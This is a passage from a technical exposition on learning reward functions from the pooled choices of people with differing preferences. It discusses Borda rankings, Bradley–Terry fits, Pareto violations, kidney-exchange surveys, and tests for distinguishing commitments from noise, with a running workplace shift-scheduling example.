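where w* is an underlying vector common to everyone and η_i is a person's random deviation from it. The deviations are independent draws from one distribution. An observer sees one sequence of L steps from each person and wants a policy π with a high value by the common standard, w* · μ(π).

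The benchmark is a uniform mixture: pick one of the people at random at the start and act as that person would throughout. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that any policy which matches the pooled feature totals does about as well as this mixture. More exactly, suppose that every feature lies between −1 and 1, that w* has length at most 1, and that the policy's feature expectations are within ε/3 of the observed average. Then its value and the mixture's differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

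n ≥ 72 d ln(2/δ) / ( ε²(1 − γ)² ) and L ≥ log_{1/γ}( 3√d / ((1 − γ)ε) )

where d is the number of features. Matching works here for the same reason as in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for one expert, and the conditions on n and L ensure that the record is a fair picture of the mixture.

The required numbers can be large. With two features and a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward can't exceed about 14. For ε = 1 and 95 percent confidence in this case, the formulas give about 53,000 people and 36 steps from each. These numbers guarantee the result, but smaller ones may well be enough in practice.

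This theorem holds for any personal weights, so the people don't have to be alike. In the park, the policy with the mixed routes is therefore exactly as good as the mixture of cyclists and riders by any standard that counts only left and right turns. This guarantee is useful only if the mixture is itself good, which requires the deviations to be small.

If the deviations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mixture's expected value falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to dσ. The reason is fairly simple. Write μ_i for the feature expectations of person i and μ* for those of the policy that is best by the common standard. Person i's policy is the best one for w_i, so (w* + η_i) · μ_i ≥ (w* + η_i) · μ*. Rearranging gives

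w* · μ* − w* · μ_i ≤ η_i · (μ_i − μ*)

The left side is the loss from copying person i, and the right side is small when the deviation is small. Adding more people doesn't remove this loss, because deviations can only make behaviour worse by the common standard, so the losses don't cancel out.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that no method for recovering w* can beat the mixture in the worst case. They construct a single decision with three options, one of which is best by the common standard, and set it up so that deviations lead a third of people to choose each one. They then find a second w* that makes a different option best and also splits people into equal thirds. Even an infinitely large record of choices would look the same in both cases, so for any method there is some w* for which it does no better than the mixture.

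Typical cases can be easier. In simulations with 500 people and one decision, Noothigattu and colleagues used a method that was given the form of the deviations. It usually found the best of three options, sometimes even when hardly anyone had chosen it. In those cases, the most popular option was often wrong.

How reassuring this is depends on what "like-minded" means. Noothigattu and colleagues defend the assumption that people are like-minded with an analogy from John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but make slips when tired or distracted, and people may likewise share moral rules but apply them imperfectly. On this view, w* is what people would act on if they made no slips. But when one worker keeps Saturday holy and a colleague takes the Saturday shift, neither has made a slip. Treating their difference as noise assumes that there is one right answer about Saturdays and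 that both have missed it.

The formula alone doesn't exclude such workers, since any collection of weights can be written as an average plus deviations. If w_sat is 0 for half the firm and −30 for the other half, the average is −15 and everyone deviates by 15. The theorem about the mixture still holds, but it guarantees very little when the deviations are as large as the average. It also defines success by the preferences of a worker who prices a Saturday at £150, and the firm has no such worker. Noothigattu and colleagues make the assumption partly for this reason, warning that if people's rewards diverge wildly, the combined policy may not produce coherent behaviour.

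### Three drivers and one reward function

People often agree about some things and differ about others, which falls between these two cases. In *Do as the Romans Do*, Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026) simulated such a group on a four-lane highway. They trained three drivers to go fast and avoid crashes, and rewarded each for keeping to a different lane (Lane 0, Lane 1 or Lane 2). No driver preferred Lane 3.

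The baseline was a single reward function fitted to all three drivers with adversarial IRL. This method trains a reward function alongside a network that is trained to distinguish the demonstrators' driving from the program's. Over 50 test runs, the resulting driver survived 30.4 steps on average, compared with 33.0 for the demonstrators. It spent 37.5 percent of its time in Lane 1, the middle of the three preferred lanes. A program that copied the demonstrators' actions without inferring a reward survived 31.7 steps and spent 36.1 percent of its time in Lane 1.

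The researchers conclude that fitting one reward to conflicting drivers produced a compromise that drove worse than the drivers it learned from. The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. The standard error on the 30.4 steps is 1.7, so the shortfall of 2.6 steps could be due to chance. If each demonstrator had kept strictly to its own lane, a perfect copy of their average would have spent 33 percent of its time in Lane 1, and 37.5 percent is not far above that.

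The baseline was also a poor starting point for learning a new preference. When the researchers retrained it to prefer Lane 3, it survived for 26.0 steps. A driver that had first learned to prefer Lane 0 survived for 34.9 steps after the same retraining and spent more time in Lane 3. One wrong preference may be easier to replace than a blend of three, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because the Lane 0 driver had learned from the true rewards. A method that separated the drivers' common goals from their lane preferences survived longer than either, at 37.9 steps.

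### Comparisons and the Borda score

For chatbots, the usual data are people's comparisons between answers. A single reward function fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks the answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) states the ranking result as a theorem for data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't recorded, such as who made them.

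The proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out in full, is short. Suppose that there are m options, that people compare every pair equally often, and that each option can have any reward. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and σ(t) for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). With unlimited data, the pooled Bradley–Terry fit maximises

Σ_{y≠z} P(y ≻ z) log σ( r(y) − r(z) )

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

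Σ_{z≠y} P(y ≻ z) = Σ_{z≠y} σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The left side is m − 1 times the Borda score of y. Adding ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself, makes the right side f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all m options. Since f is the same for every option and always increases with t, one option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The fit returns a Borda ranking whether the answers come from one noisy person or from two groups with opposite commitments, because the proof doesn't assume that anyone chooses the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. The proof does assume that the best fit is finite, which fails if one set of options wins every comparison against the rest.

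Suppose another firm asks its workers to compare three shifts. A is a Saturday shift with premium pay, B is a Wednesday shift, and C is the same Wednesday shift for £5 less. The 55 percent who choose by pay rank them A, B, C. The 45 percent who never work on Saturday rank them B, C, A.

| Shift | Share preferring it to each alternative | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% over B, 55% over C | 0.55 | 0 |
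| B | 45% over A, 100% over C | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% over A, 0% over B | 0.225 | −0.99 |

B has the highest fitted reward, although 55 percent of people prefer A to B. The fitted rewards predict that only 37 percent do. Nobody wants C, but including it raises B's reward relative to A's because everyone prefers B to C. If the firm drops C from the survey, A's fitted reward is 0.2 units higher than B's.

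Recommending B might be reasonable, since B is nobody's last choice, while 45 percent of the workers would take a pay cut to avoid A. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that rewards broad acceptability, and report the standard complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. But the result depends on which extra option happens to be on the list. If C were the Saturday shift for £5 less, and everyone still preferred the better-paid of two otherwise equal shifts, A's score would rise to 0.775 and B's would fall to 0.45. The fitted function would then recommend Saturday, even though the workers' commitments were the same.

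A large enough group gets its own ranking in full. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that this happens once the group's share of the data exceeds

(m − 1) / (m + N)

N is the smallest number of options that the group ranks between any two options people disagree about. For the three shifts, the pay-driven workers rank nothing between A and B, so N is 0 and the threshold is two-thirds. This matches the Borda scores, where A overtakes B at exactly that point. The threshold is a share of answers, so a small group can pass it by answering more questions than everyone else.

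Lin and Brown also report that if everyone prefers safe behaviour to unsafe behaviour, a single reward function learned from unlimited pooled data will rate safe behaviour higher, however much people's other goals differ. In a simulated test, one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward function still rated safe behaviour higher, but it also gave extra reward to whatever that group liked.

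### A pooled fit to real people

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, fitted one set of scores to the choices of people who disagreed about who should receive a kidney. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. A program looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. The researchers wanted to break these ties according to the public's moral views.

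The researchers recruited 289 people online and described eight imaginary patients to them. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each person chose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs. The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and gave each patient profile a Bradley–Terry score, which is the exponential of a reward.

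Everyone compared every pair, so a profile's Borda score is the percentage of its comparisons it won. The young, healthy light drinker won 94.0 percent and the old heavy drinker with cancer won 6.4 percent. The fitted scores run from 1 to 0.003 and rank all eight profiles in the same order as the Borda scores, as the theorem guarantees.

The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret. The top profile scores 1 and the next scores 0.24, but Freedman and colleagues caution that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. The gap measures how rarely people chose the second patient over the first, which may not reflect how much they thought was at stake.

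In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 percent of patients found a match with or without the scores, but with the scores, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Most of this effect was on patients whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order made very little difference, so in this application the results depended almost entirely on the Borda order.

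*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) criticises the pooled method for always favouring a young, healthy light drinker over a young, healthy heavy drinker, although some respondents chose the heavy drinker. To measure how well the matches satisfied people with varied views, Freedman drew reward functions at random from a distribution fitted to the same answers and checked where the matched patients ranked in them, with 1 the best and 8 the worst. The median rank was 4.06 when the program ignored moral preferences, 3.66 when it used the pooled scores, and 3.24 when it used randomly drawn reward functions. The measure favours the last approach because it relies on the same draws. The pooled scores achieved about half of the improvement that the randomly drawn reward functions did.

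The survey may also have hidden some commitments. The researchers had first asked 100 other people which attributes a policy morally ought to consider. Age appeared in eighty answers as something to consider and in ten as something not to consider. Someone in the main survey who believed that age must never count still had to choose between patients who differed only in age. If that person picked at random, the pooled fit would show a slightly weaker preference for the young rather than an objection to using age at all.

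### Near-duplicate options

Freedman and colleagues chose eight clearly different patients and had people compare every pair equally often. Other data sets can have much more haphazard options. A language model may produce one answer in a dozen wordings and another answer only once, and this imbalance can change a Borda ranking.

Suppose that 60 percent of workers prefer a Saturday shift to a Wednesday shift, 65 percent prefer Saturday to Monday, and 80 percent prefer Wednesday to Monday. A shift's Borda score is the average share of workers who prefer it to each of the other shifts. Saturday scores 0.625 and Wednesday 0.6, so a reward function fitted to everyone's choices ranks Saturday first. The firm then adds a second Monday shift that starts five minutes later. Workers split evenly between the two Monday shifts and compare each of them with the other shifts as before. The comparison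 with Monday now counts twice, which helps Wednesday more than Saturday. Wednesday's score rises to 0.667 and Saturday's to 0.633, so the fitted function ranks Wednesday first.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to options that have close neighbours. If the two Monday shifts share the weight of one, Saturday comes first again. The remedy requires someone to decide which options count as close, and it requires people to split almost evenly between options that are almost identical. The second condition fails for the Wednesday shift that paid £5 less. Even if the difference were a penny, everyone might still prefer the better-paid shift, in which case B would still beat A after B and C had shared their weight.

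### Reversing a unanimous preference

When every option can have its own reward, a pooled fit never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to some third option also prefers y to it, so y has the higher Borda score. But a program that has to judge new options needs a reward function based on features, and a pooled fit restricted to such functions can reverse a unanimous preference.

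Sometimes the features can't express the right ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three options at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward function can rank them in ascending or descending order, but it can't put the middle one first. If a scheduling program used a linear reward function whose only feature was the number of Saturdays worked, it could never rank one Saturday above both none and two, even if all the workers wanted exactly one.

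A fitted reward function can reverse a unanimous preference even when the features can express that preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this for linear reward functions in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Such a reversal violates Pareto optimality, which requires one option to rank above another if everyone prefers it. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry fit and many other methods that penalise disagreement with people's answers. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the published proof, but the theorem holds once that value is corrected.

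The construction uses six options and translates easily into rosters with two features, hours of Saturday work and hours of training. Start with three:

- Roster A has 9 Saturday hours and 4 training hours.
- Roster B has 5 Saturday hours and 4 training hours.
- Roster C has 1 Saturday hour and no training.

Two-thirds of the workers like Saturday work for the money and value an hour of training twice as much, so they rank the rosters A, B, C. The others care only about avoiding Saturday work and rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits two to one in favour of the roster with more Saturday hours, so the best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are evenly spaced. The Saturday hours are also evenly spaced, at 9, 5 and 1, so a weight on Saturday hours alone can produce these rewards, and the fitted weight on training is exactly zero.

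Suppose each roster also has a near-copy. Each copy has ten minutes less Saturday work, and the copy of C also has ten minutes more training. Everyone prefers this copy to C, two-thirds of the workers because of the training and one-third because of the shorter Saturday. But refitting hardly changes the weights, which are now about 0.11 for a Saturday hour and 0.01 for a training hour. The copy of C loses more from the missing Saturday work than it gains from the training, so the fitted function ranks it below C and predicts an almost even split between the two, even though everyone prefers the copy.

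In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) attribute the failure to the limit that disagreement places on the total size of the weights. Large weights increase the loss because a confident prediction is badly wrong about whoever takes the other side. Within this limit, the fit depends most on comparisons that are common or involve large differences. The six rosters form fifteen pairs, twelve of which differ by roughly four Saturday hours or more. The unanimous preference concerns ten minutes in a single pair, so getting it wrong adds very little to the loss.

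A more flexible reward function doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of a fixed width. For each such model, they construct a set of options on which it fails, so the proof doesn't show that failure is common. They also note that the larger the group, the less often all its members will agree.

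Nasipuri and colleagues compared an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit with a method that directly penalises contradictions of unanimous and majority preferences, using a data set of real people's judgments called Machine Deliberation. Their method produced 16 percent fewer contradictions, so the ordinary fit makes avoidable ones. However, the total combines both kinds, and most may have been contradictions of majority preferences.

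Choosing the comparisons more carefully could preserve unanimous preferences without changing the fitting method. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, a linear fit preserves them if the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features equally and all involve differences of the same size. A firm could try to design a survey that meets these conditions, although ordinary choices between shifts won't. Even with such data, the fitted function can contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair.

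## Telling different commitments from noise, error and circumstance

A pooled fit doesn't show when it combines two opposed groups, so someone has to check whether the workers really differ. Even if they do, the cause may not be a commitment. A worker who has no bus on Saturdays turns down the same shifts as one who observes the Sabbath.

### Recording who chose

Suppose the premium is the same every week, and the log has one choice from each of a hundred workers, fifty of whom took Saturday. All hundred workers could be undecided, each as likely to take Saturday as not, or fifty could always take Saturday and the other fifty never take it. In either case, a worker drawn at random has an even chance of taking Saturday, so no analysis of this log can distinguish the two.

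Several choices from each worker can. Let p_i be the probability that worker i takes Saturday, m the average of these probabilities across the firm, and v their variance. If the weeks are independent, the number of Saturdays per worker in n weeks has a variance of

n m(1 − m) + n(n − 1) v

The term with m alone is the variance if everybody had the same probability. The term with v comes from lasting differences between people, and it is zero when n = 1, however much they differ. With ten weeks and m = ½, identical undecided workers give a variance of 2.5. If half the workers always choose one option and the other half never do, the variance is 25, because every count is either 0 or 10. With a hundred undecided workers, the measured variance would lie between about 1.8 and 3.2 in 95 percent of cases, so chance is unlikely to obscure the difference between the two groups.

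The test needs a log that records who made each choice, and many logs don't. In a blog post on IRL with a mistaken model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans expect researchers to have far more short snapshots of different people than long records of the same people. In their example, a candidate's support in the polls rises by 2 percent after a speech. This could mean that 2 percent of voters switched to her, or that 6 percent switched to her and 4 percent switched away.

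Sher, Fox and colleagues show in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices* that snapshots with different menus generally put bounds on how common each ranking is but don't determine it exactly, and that observing the same people repeatedly is one way to do so. For example, suppose half of one sample of workers choose Saturday over Wednesday, and half of another choose Saturday over Monday. The share of workers who like Saturday best of the three days could then be anything from zero to 50 percent.

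A large variance shows lasting differences between workers, but these can be mild. If half the workers take Saturday 70 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent, the variance is 6.1, although nobody has a rule. Unequal offers would also increase the variance, so the workers need to face the same premiums. The test can also miss commitments. If every worker takes the first five Saturdays, then resolves to keep the day free and refuses the next five, every count is 5 and the variance is zero. The firm should therefore look at the order of each worker's choices as well as the total.

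### Predictions that fail

The pooled function matched the shares of workers who took Saturday at £0 and £20, but predicted 81 Saturday workers at £60, when only 50 would come. Trying a new premium is therefore a useful test, as is adding a new option. Suppose half the workers choose Saturday and half choose Wednesday, and the firm then posts a second Saturday shift that pays the same and starts five minutes later. A single Boltzmann function gives all three shifts the same reward, so it predicts that 67 of the hundred workers will take one of the Saturday shifts. If half the workers never work on Saturday, only 50 will. That gap is about three and a half times the standard error, so one week is enough to detect it.

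Moods could also produce the 50, as in the dessert example, but a moody worker takes Saturday in some weeks and Wednesday in others.

Another check is whether the fitted rewards agree with the majority in each pair. If people share a reward function and choose with Boltzmann noise, the option with the higher reward should win a majority in every pair. A fitted function that ranks B above A when a clear majority choose A can't be a reward function they all share. In the survey of three shifts, 55 percent preferred A to B, but the fitted rewards predicted 37 percent. With a hundred respondents, chance would hardly ever produce such a gap. But a population may still be divided when the pooled fit reverses no majority. With only two options, for example, the fit always reproduces the majority.

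A reversal can come from features that are too crude rather than from disagreement between people, as with the roster function that couldn't rank one Saturday above both none and two. Refitting with a separate reward for every option removes that explanation. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the shifts A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, two-thirds of the workers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so every ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. A firm of identical workers who each chose A over B, B over C, and C over A two times out of three would produce the same totals, but those workers would repeatedly contradict themselves, unlike members of the three groups.

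### Choosing the number of types by held-out fit

A model with two reward functions nearly always fits the recorded choices better than a model with one, even if the extra function describes nothing real. Suppose that all hundred workers are undecided and a program sorts them into two equal groups by how many of ten Saturdays they took. By luck, one group will have taken about 62 percent of its Saturdays and the other about 38 percent. The two-type model then gives each recorded choice a typical probability (geometric mean) of 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for the one-type model. On the workers' next choices, the two-type model's score falls to 48 percent because the difference between the groups was due to chance. If the workers are instead two equal groups with opposite commitments, the two-type model scores almost 100 percent on new choices and the one-type model still scores 50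 percent.

The usual procedure is therefore to set some choices aside, fit models with one type, then two, then three to the rest, and stop when the score on the held-out choices no longer improves. The held-out choices should come from workers whose other choices are in the fitted data. Without earlier choices, there is no basis for assigning a worker to a type, so a two-type model would predict a newcomer's first choice no better than a one-type model. Holding out the highest premiums as well would test whether the types still describe people when the offers change.

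An average score can hide how poorly a model fits a small group. Suppose that 98 workers accept Saturday shifts 88 percent of the time and two never accept them. Adding a second type to the model raises the typical probability it assigns to the workers' actual choices only from 67 to 70 percent. For the two who always refuse, that probability rises from 14 percent to nearly 100 percent. A firm that cares about every worker should compare the models person by person.

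A model can also predict people's choices well and be wrong about their reasons. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99 percent of the time, and a model that includes the goal but makes small mistakes about it could predict less accurately. They cite a similar case from the study of language, where models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models based on grammatical trees, although linguists believe that sentences have a tree structure.

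### Counting the types needed for an exact fit

Economists have a method that uses revealed preference instead of an error term. It assumes that someone who could have afforded another basket of goods but didn't buy it likes their own basket at least as much. Suppose one household buys three litres of whole milk and one of skimmed when whole milk costs £2 a litre and skimmed £1. Another buys one litre of whole and three of skimmed when whole milk costs £1 and skimmed £2. Each spends £7 and could have bought the other's basket for £5. No single utility function in which more milk is better can explain both purchases, so the households must belong to different types.

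Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, use contradictions like this to bound the smallest number of types that would explain every purchase in a data set perfectly. In survey data with 500 observations, they found that four or five types were enough. Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, describes the same kind of problem as colouring a map. If a line connects every two people whose choices contradict each other, the number of types is the smallest number of colours needed so that no two connected people share a colour.

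Four or five types is a small number for 500 observations, but it is a minimum. Two households with very different tastes count as one type if they never made contradictory choices at the prices and budgets they faced. The firm's log is an extreme case. If we treat every choice between Saturday and Wednesday as a separate observation, two types always suffice, because one can always take Saturday and the other can always refuse it. The test therefore can't distinguish a hundred undecided workers from a workforce split into two committed halves.

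Castillo and Freer show in *Revealed Differences* that the number of types found depends heavily on whether each person's choices are kept together. They used an experiment in which 1,182 people from a random sample of the Dutch population each divided 25 budgets between two risky assets. When they applied Crawford and Pendakur's method and treated every budget as a separate person, 11 types explained all 29,550 choices. They then kept each person's choices together and counted two people as different if their combined choices were less consistent than those of the less consistent person alone. This produced 131 types, or 101 with another measure of inconsistency.

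The larger number suggests that the first method missed a lot of variety, but it isn't a count of commitments, because the experiment was about financial risk and small differences in taste could create a type. Castillo and Freer also found that sex, education and income did little to explain which people differed. If the same is true of choices about Saturdays, the firm can't work out its employees' commitments from their personnel records.

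### When some people choose more consistently

Once the firm has found lasting differences, the simplest explanation to rule out is that people want the same thing but pursue it with different consistency. Suppose everyone prefers Saturday, but only half the workers take it every time, while the rest pick at random because they aren't paying attention. Over ten weeks, the number of Saturdays each worker takes has a variance of 7.5, four times what it would be if all the workers were equally consistent and the average were the same. The workers share one reward function and differ only in the consistency parameter β.

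How consistently people choose affects how often they pick their favourite option, but not which option is their favourite. As long as β is zero or more, a worker who shares the preference for Saturday takes it at least half the time. The chance that such a worker refuses ten Saturdays in a row is at most 1 in 1,024, so inattention doesn't explain it if fifty workers out of a hundred do so.

A negative β, which means that a person tends to choose options with lower reward, could reflect a different commitment. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) fit people's comparisons of chatbot answers using one shared reward function and, in place of β, a scale that depends on information about the person and can be negative. They interpret a scale of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour.

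The model could fit the choices of the firm's workers who refuse Saturday shifts by giving them a negative scale, which treats them as people who want the extra pay and reliably choose against it. Offering them a choice between two Wednesday shifts at different wages would reveal the mistake. A negative scale reverses every preference, so the model would predict that they take the lower wage, but workers who keep Saturday holy will take the higher one.

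The model also needs an assumption about whose choices to trust because, as with a single person, choices alone determine neither the size nor the sign of the scale. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing part of the scale function in advance. The firm could fix the scale at 1 for either the pay-driven workers or the others. Both options fit the Saturday choices equally well, but the group whose scale isn't fixed looks perverse.

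Liu and colleagues motivate their model with a data set of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who differ in religion, attentiveness and expertise. A scale naturally describes attentiveness, but religion may change which answer a person wants, and no positive scale can represent that.

Noothigattu and colleagues modeled like-minded people as each having weights that deviate from a common set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) allows for more variety by adding a consistency parameter for each person. The resulting model can fit any worker's weights, but it counts every deviation from the common, "true" weights as an inaccuracy.

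Choices can't show that a deviation is an inaccuracy. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true weights give the best possible fit but that other weights fit equally well. If the weight on Saturday is 0 for half the firm and −30 for the rest, the true weight could be 0, with the second group in error by −30, or it could equally be −30, with the first group in error by +30. The firm would learn more by giving workers better information and time to reconsider, because errors should tend to disappear while commitments the workers still endorse should remain.

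### Patience, beliefs, options and skill

Other differences between people can reverse a favourite even when everyone shares a reward function and chooses consistently.

**Patience.** Suppose each Wednesday shift includes training that adds £1 to the worker's pay in every later week. That training is worth £99 today to a worker with a weekly discount factor of 0.99, and £9 to one with a factor of 0.9. If Saturday pays £20 more, the patient worker always chooses Wednesday and the impatient one always chooses Saturday, though both care only about money. If the firm offered the same training on Saturday, the patient worker would switch, but someone who keeps Saturday holy wouldn't.

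*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, some doctors in a hospital take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others, which suggests a shorter planning horizon. Earlier work had shown that the behaviour of two experts with different, known discount factors is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Yao and colleagues prove that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, then under a maximum-entropy model either no reward function reproduces the experts' behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant. Even when one does, it may not be the true reward function.

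In the experiments with more than two experts, only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit, so researchers may often be able to recover both the reward and the factors. Checking which discount factors allow a fit could also help to test for commitments. If no set of them lets one reward function fit everybody, differences in patience aren't the whole explanation. But a successful fit doesn't prove that patience is the cause, because the method assumes a shared reward. For example, a doctor who removes ventilators early may be following a personal rule, even if a difference in patience would fit the same choices.

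People can also be impatient in an inconsistent way. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. After Alice has waited six days, a model that assumes rational choice with some noise gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the task, while a model that allows for procrastination never gives that a high probability. The same mistake could make a worker who keeps putting off Saturday training look like someone with a rule against it. Deadlines would help distinguish the two, since a procrastinator tends to act just before one.

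**Beliefs.** In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that this person knew the opening hours will infer that the person likes walking. At the firm, some workers may believe that accepting one Saturday puts them on the list for every Saturday. They could refuse every premium even if they don't mind working an occasional Saturday. The firm can test this by telling everyone the actual rule. If workers trust the explanation and still refuse, they are refusing for some other reason.

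**Options.** An observer who wrongly thinks that someone could have taken an action may conclude that they strongly value avoiding it, as Steinhardt and Evans point out. An unavailable option is the hardest cause to distinguish from a commitment by looking at prices. A worker who can't get to the site on Saturday will refuse both £20 and £200, and so will one who has resolved never to work that day. Offering free transport would distinguish the two workers if transport was the only obstacle. The log should also record which shifts each worker saw.

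**Skill.** *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions people who operate a robotic arm without being used to its controls, which leads the robot to infer the wrong goal. A worker may avoid Saturdays because that shift requires driving a forklift, which they do badly. Training would change this worker's choices, but a quicker check is to offer them a Saturday shift that doesn't need the forklift.

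Kim and colleagues infer rewards from imperfect people's choices by setting a limit on how far each person may fall short of the best result. They prove that this method can recover the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to that behaviour. The limits must be correct, and people's mistakes must differ enough to rule out the wrong rewards.

The same limits can help check whether people share a reward at all. Suppose the premium is £10 in half the weeks and £60 in the other half, a pound is worth the same to everyone, and fifty workers always take Saturday while fifty always refuse. If nobody falls short by more than £2 a week, the price of a Saturday must be at most £14 to explain the first group's choices and at least £56 to explain the second's, so no shared price fits both. The smallest limit that allows a shared price is £12.50 a week, which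 puts the price at £35. Both groups would then be losing £12.50 a week by mistake, which is hard to believe when the choice only involves ticking a box.

### Small errors in the model

No firm can completely rule out every other explanation, so it matters how much a slightly wrong model distorts the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that the distortion can be large when actions are continuous, as in steering. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because this person departs from the model at precisely the recorded actions.

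They also prove a more encouraging result under an extra condition:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's. The condition is that the curvature of an action's log-probability, as the weights change, never falls below a number c. Under this condition, a better model of the person guarantees a smaller maximum error. Hong and colleagues ran tests on grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated biases and with data from real people, and found that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

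The guarantee is weakest for people with firm commitments, who matter most here. For a choice between two shifts, the curvature with respect to the Saturday weight is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking Saturday. It is 0.25 when the worker is undecided and about 0.001 when the worker accepts one offer in a thousand. If the range of possible weights has to include the weight of someone that firm, the bound on the error is 250 times looser than for undecided workers.

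Suppose two workers would never knowingly accept a Saturday shift, the premium is always £20, and w_pay is 0.1. One accepts by mistake, by ticking the wrong box, once in 1,000 weeks, and the other does so once in 100,000. Given enough data, a Boltzmann fit puts the price of a Saturday at £89 for the first worker and £135 for the second. The prices differ only because one worker fills in forms more carefully, which changes their behaviour in fewer than one week in a thousand.

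Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. They argue that the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of error. A reward function with values near zero is very close to its negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite order. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. IRL gets this ranking right with a correct Boltzmann model and unlimited data, but they find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also cite a finding by Freedman and others that a mistake about a person's options can be catastrophic.

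These results are compatible, since Skalse and Abate show what can go wrong and Hong and colleagues tested some ordinary cases where it didn't. A firm can check its own case by refitting with different assumptions about noise and patience. The estimate is probably usable if a worker's price for a Saturday stays near £20 under each set of assumptions. If the price moves from £89 to £135, the firm knows only that the worker refuses Saturdays.

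### What evidence of a commitment would look like

If a worker keeps refusing for a year, a passing mood can't explain it, but habit or the lack of a bus still could. Continued refusal is better evidence of a commitment if circumstances change during that time. If the firm starts running a Saturday bus, changes the default on its booking form and explains the rules again, and the worker still refuses, most of the rival explanations look unlikely. A change of behaviour is weaker evidence against a commitment, because the worker may have withdrawn the commitment or no longer need to keep it, for example because a sick friend has recovered.

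Refusing every premium offered for a Saturday shift rules out an ordinary dislike, at least up to the largest offer. Someone who dislikes Saturdays as much as losing £80 should start to accept at a premium of about £80, while someone with a commitment should almost never accept at any premium. The offers have to be real, since Baron and Leshner found that people often relax absolute statements when they think about counterexamples. It also helps to know that the worker responds to money elsewhere. A worker who always takes the better-paid of two Wednesday shifts but refuses £200 for a Saturday clearly reads the offers and wants the pay. If the same worker covers a Saturday for nothing in an emergency, no fixed price explains both choices.

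Neither kind of evidence shows what the commitment is about, so the firm also has to ask the worker. The worker can say whether it is about painting or rest, and can mention exceptions that haven't come up yet. But these answers can be wrong, because workers may describe a dislike as a principle if principles get them better rosters, and Chang thinks people can make commitments unconsciously.

The firm can test the account by using it to predict choices about other shifts. Someone who keeps the Jewish Sabbath, which runs from Friday evening to nightfall on Saturday, should also refuse a Friday evening shift but may accept one late on Saturday night. A painter who needs daylight should be willing to work either. If the choices match the prediction, the firm has evidence for the account that more refusals of the ordinary Saturday shift would not have provided. If they don't match, the worker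 may still have a commitment, but the firm doesn't yet know what it is.

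## Fitting several reward functions, or a shared part with personal parts

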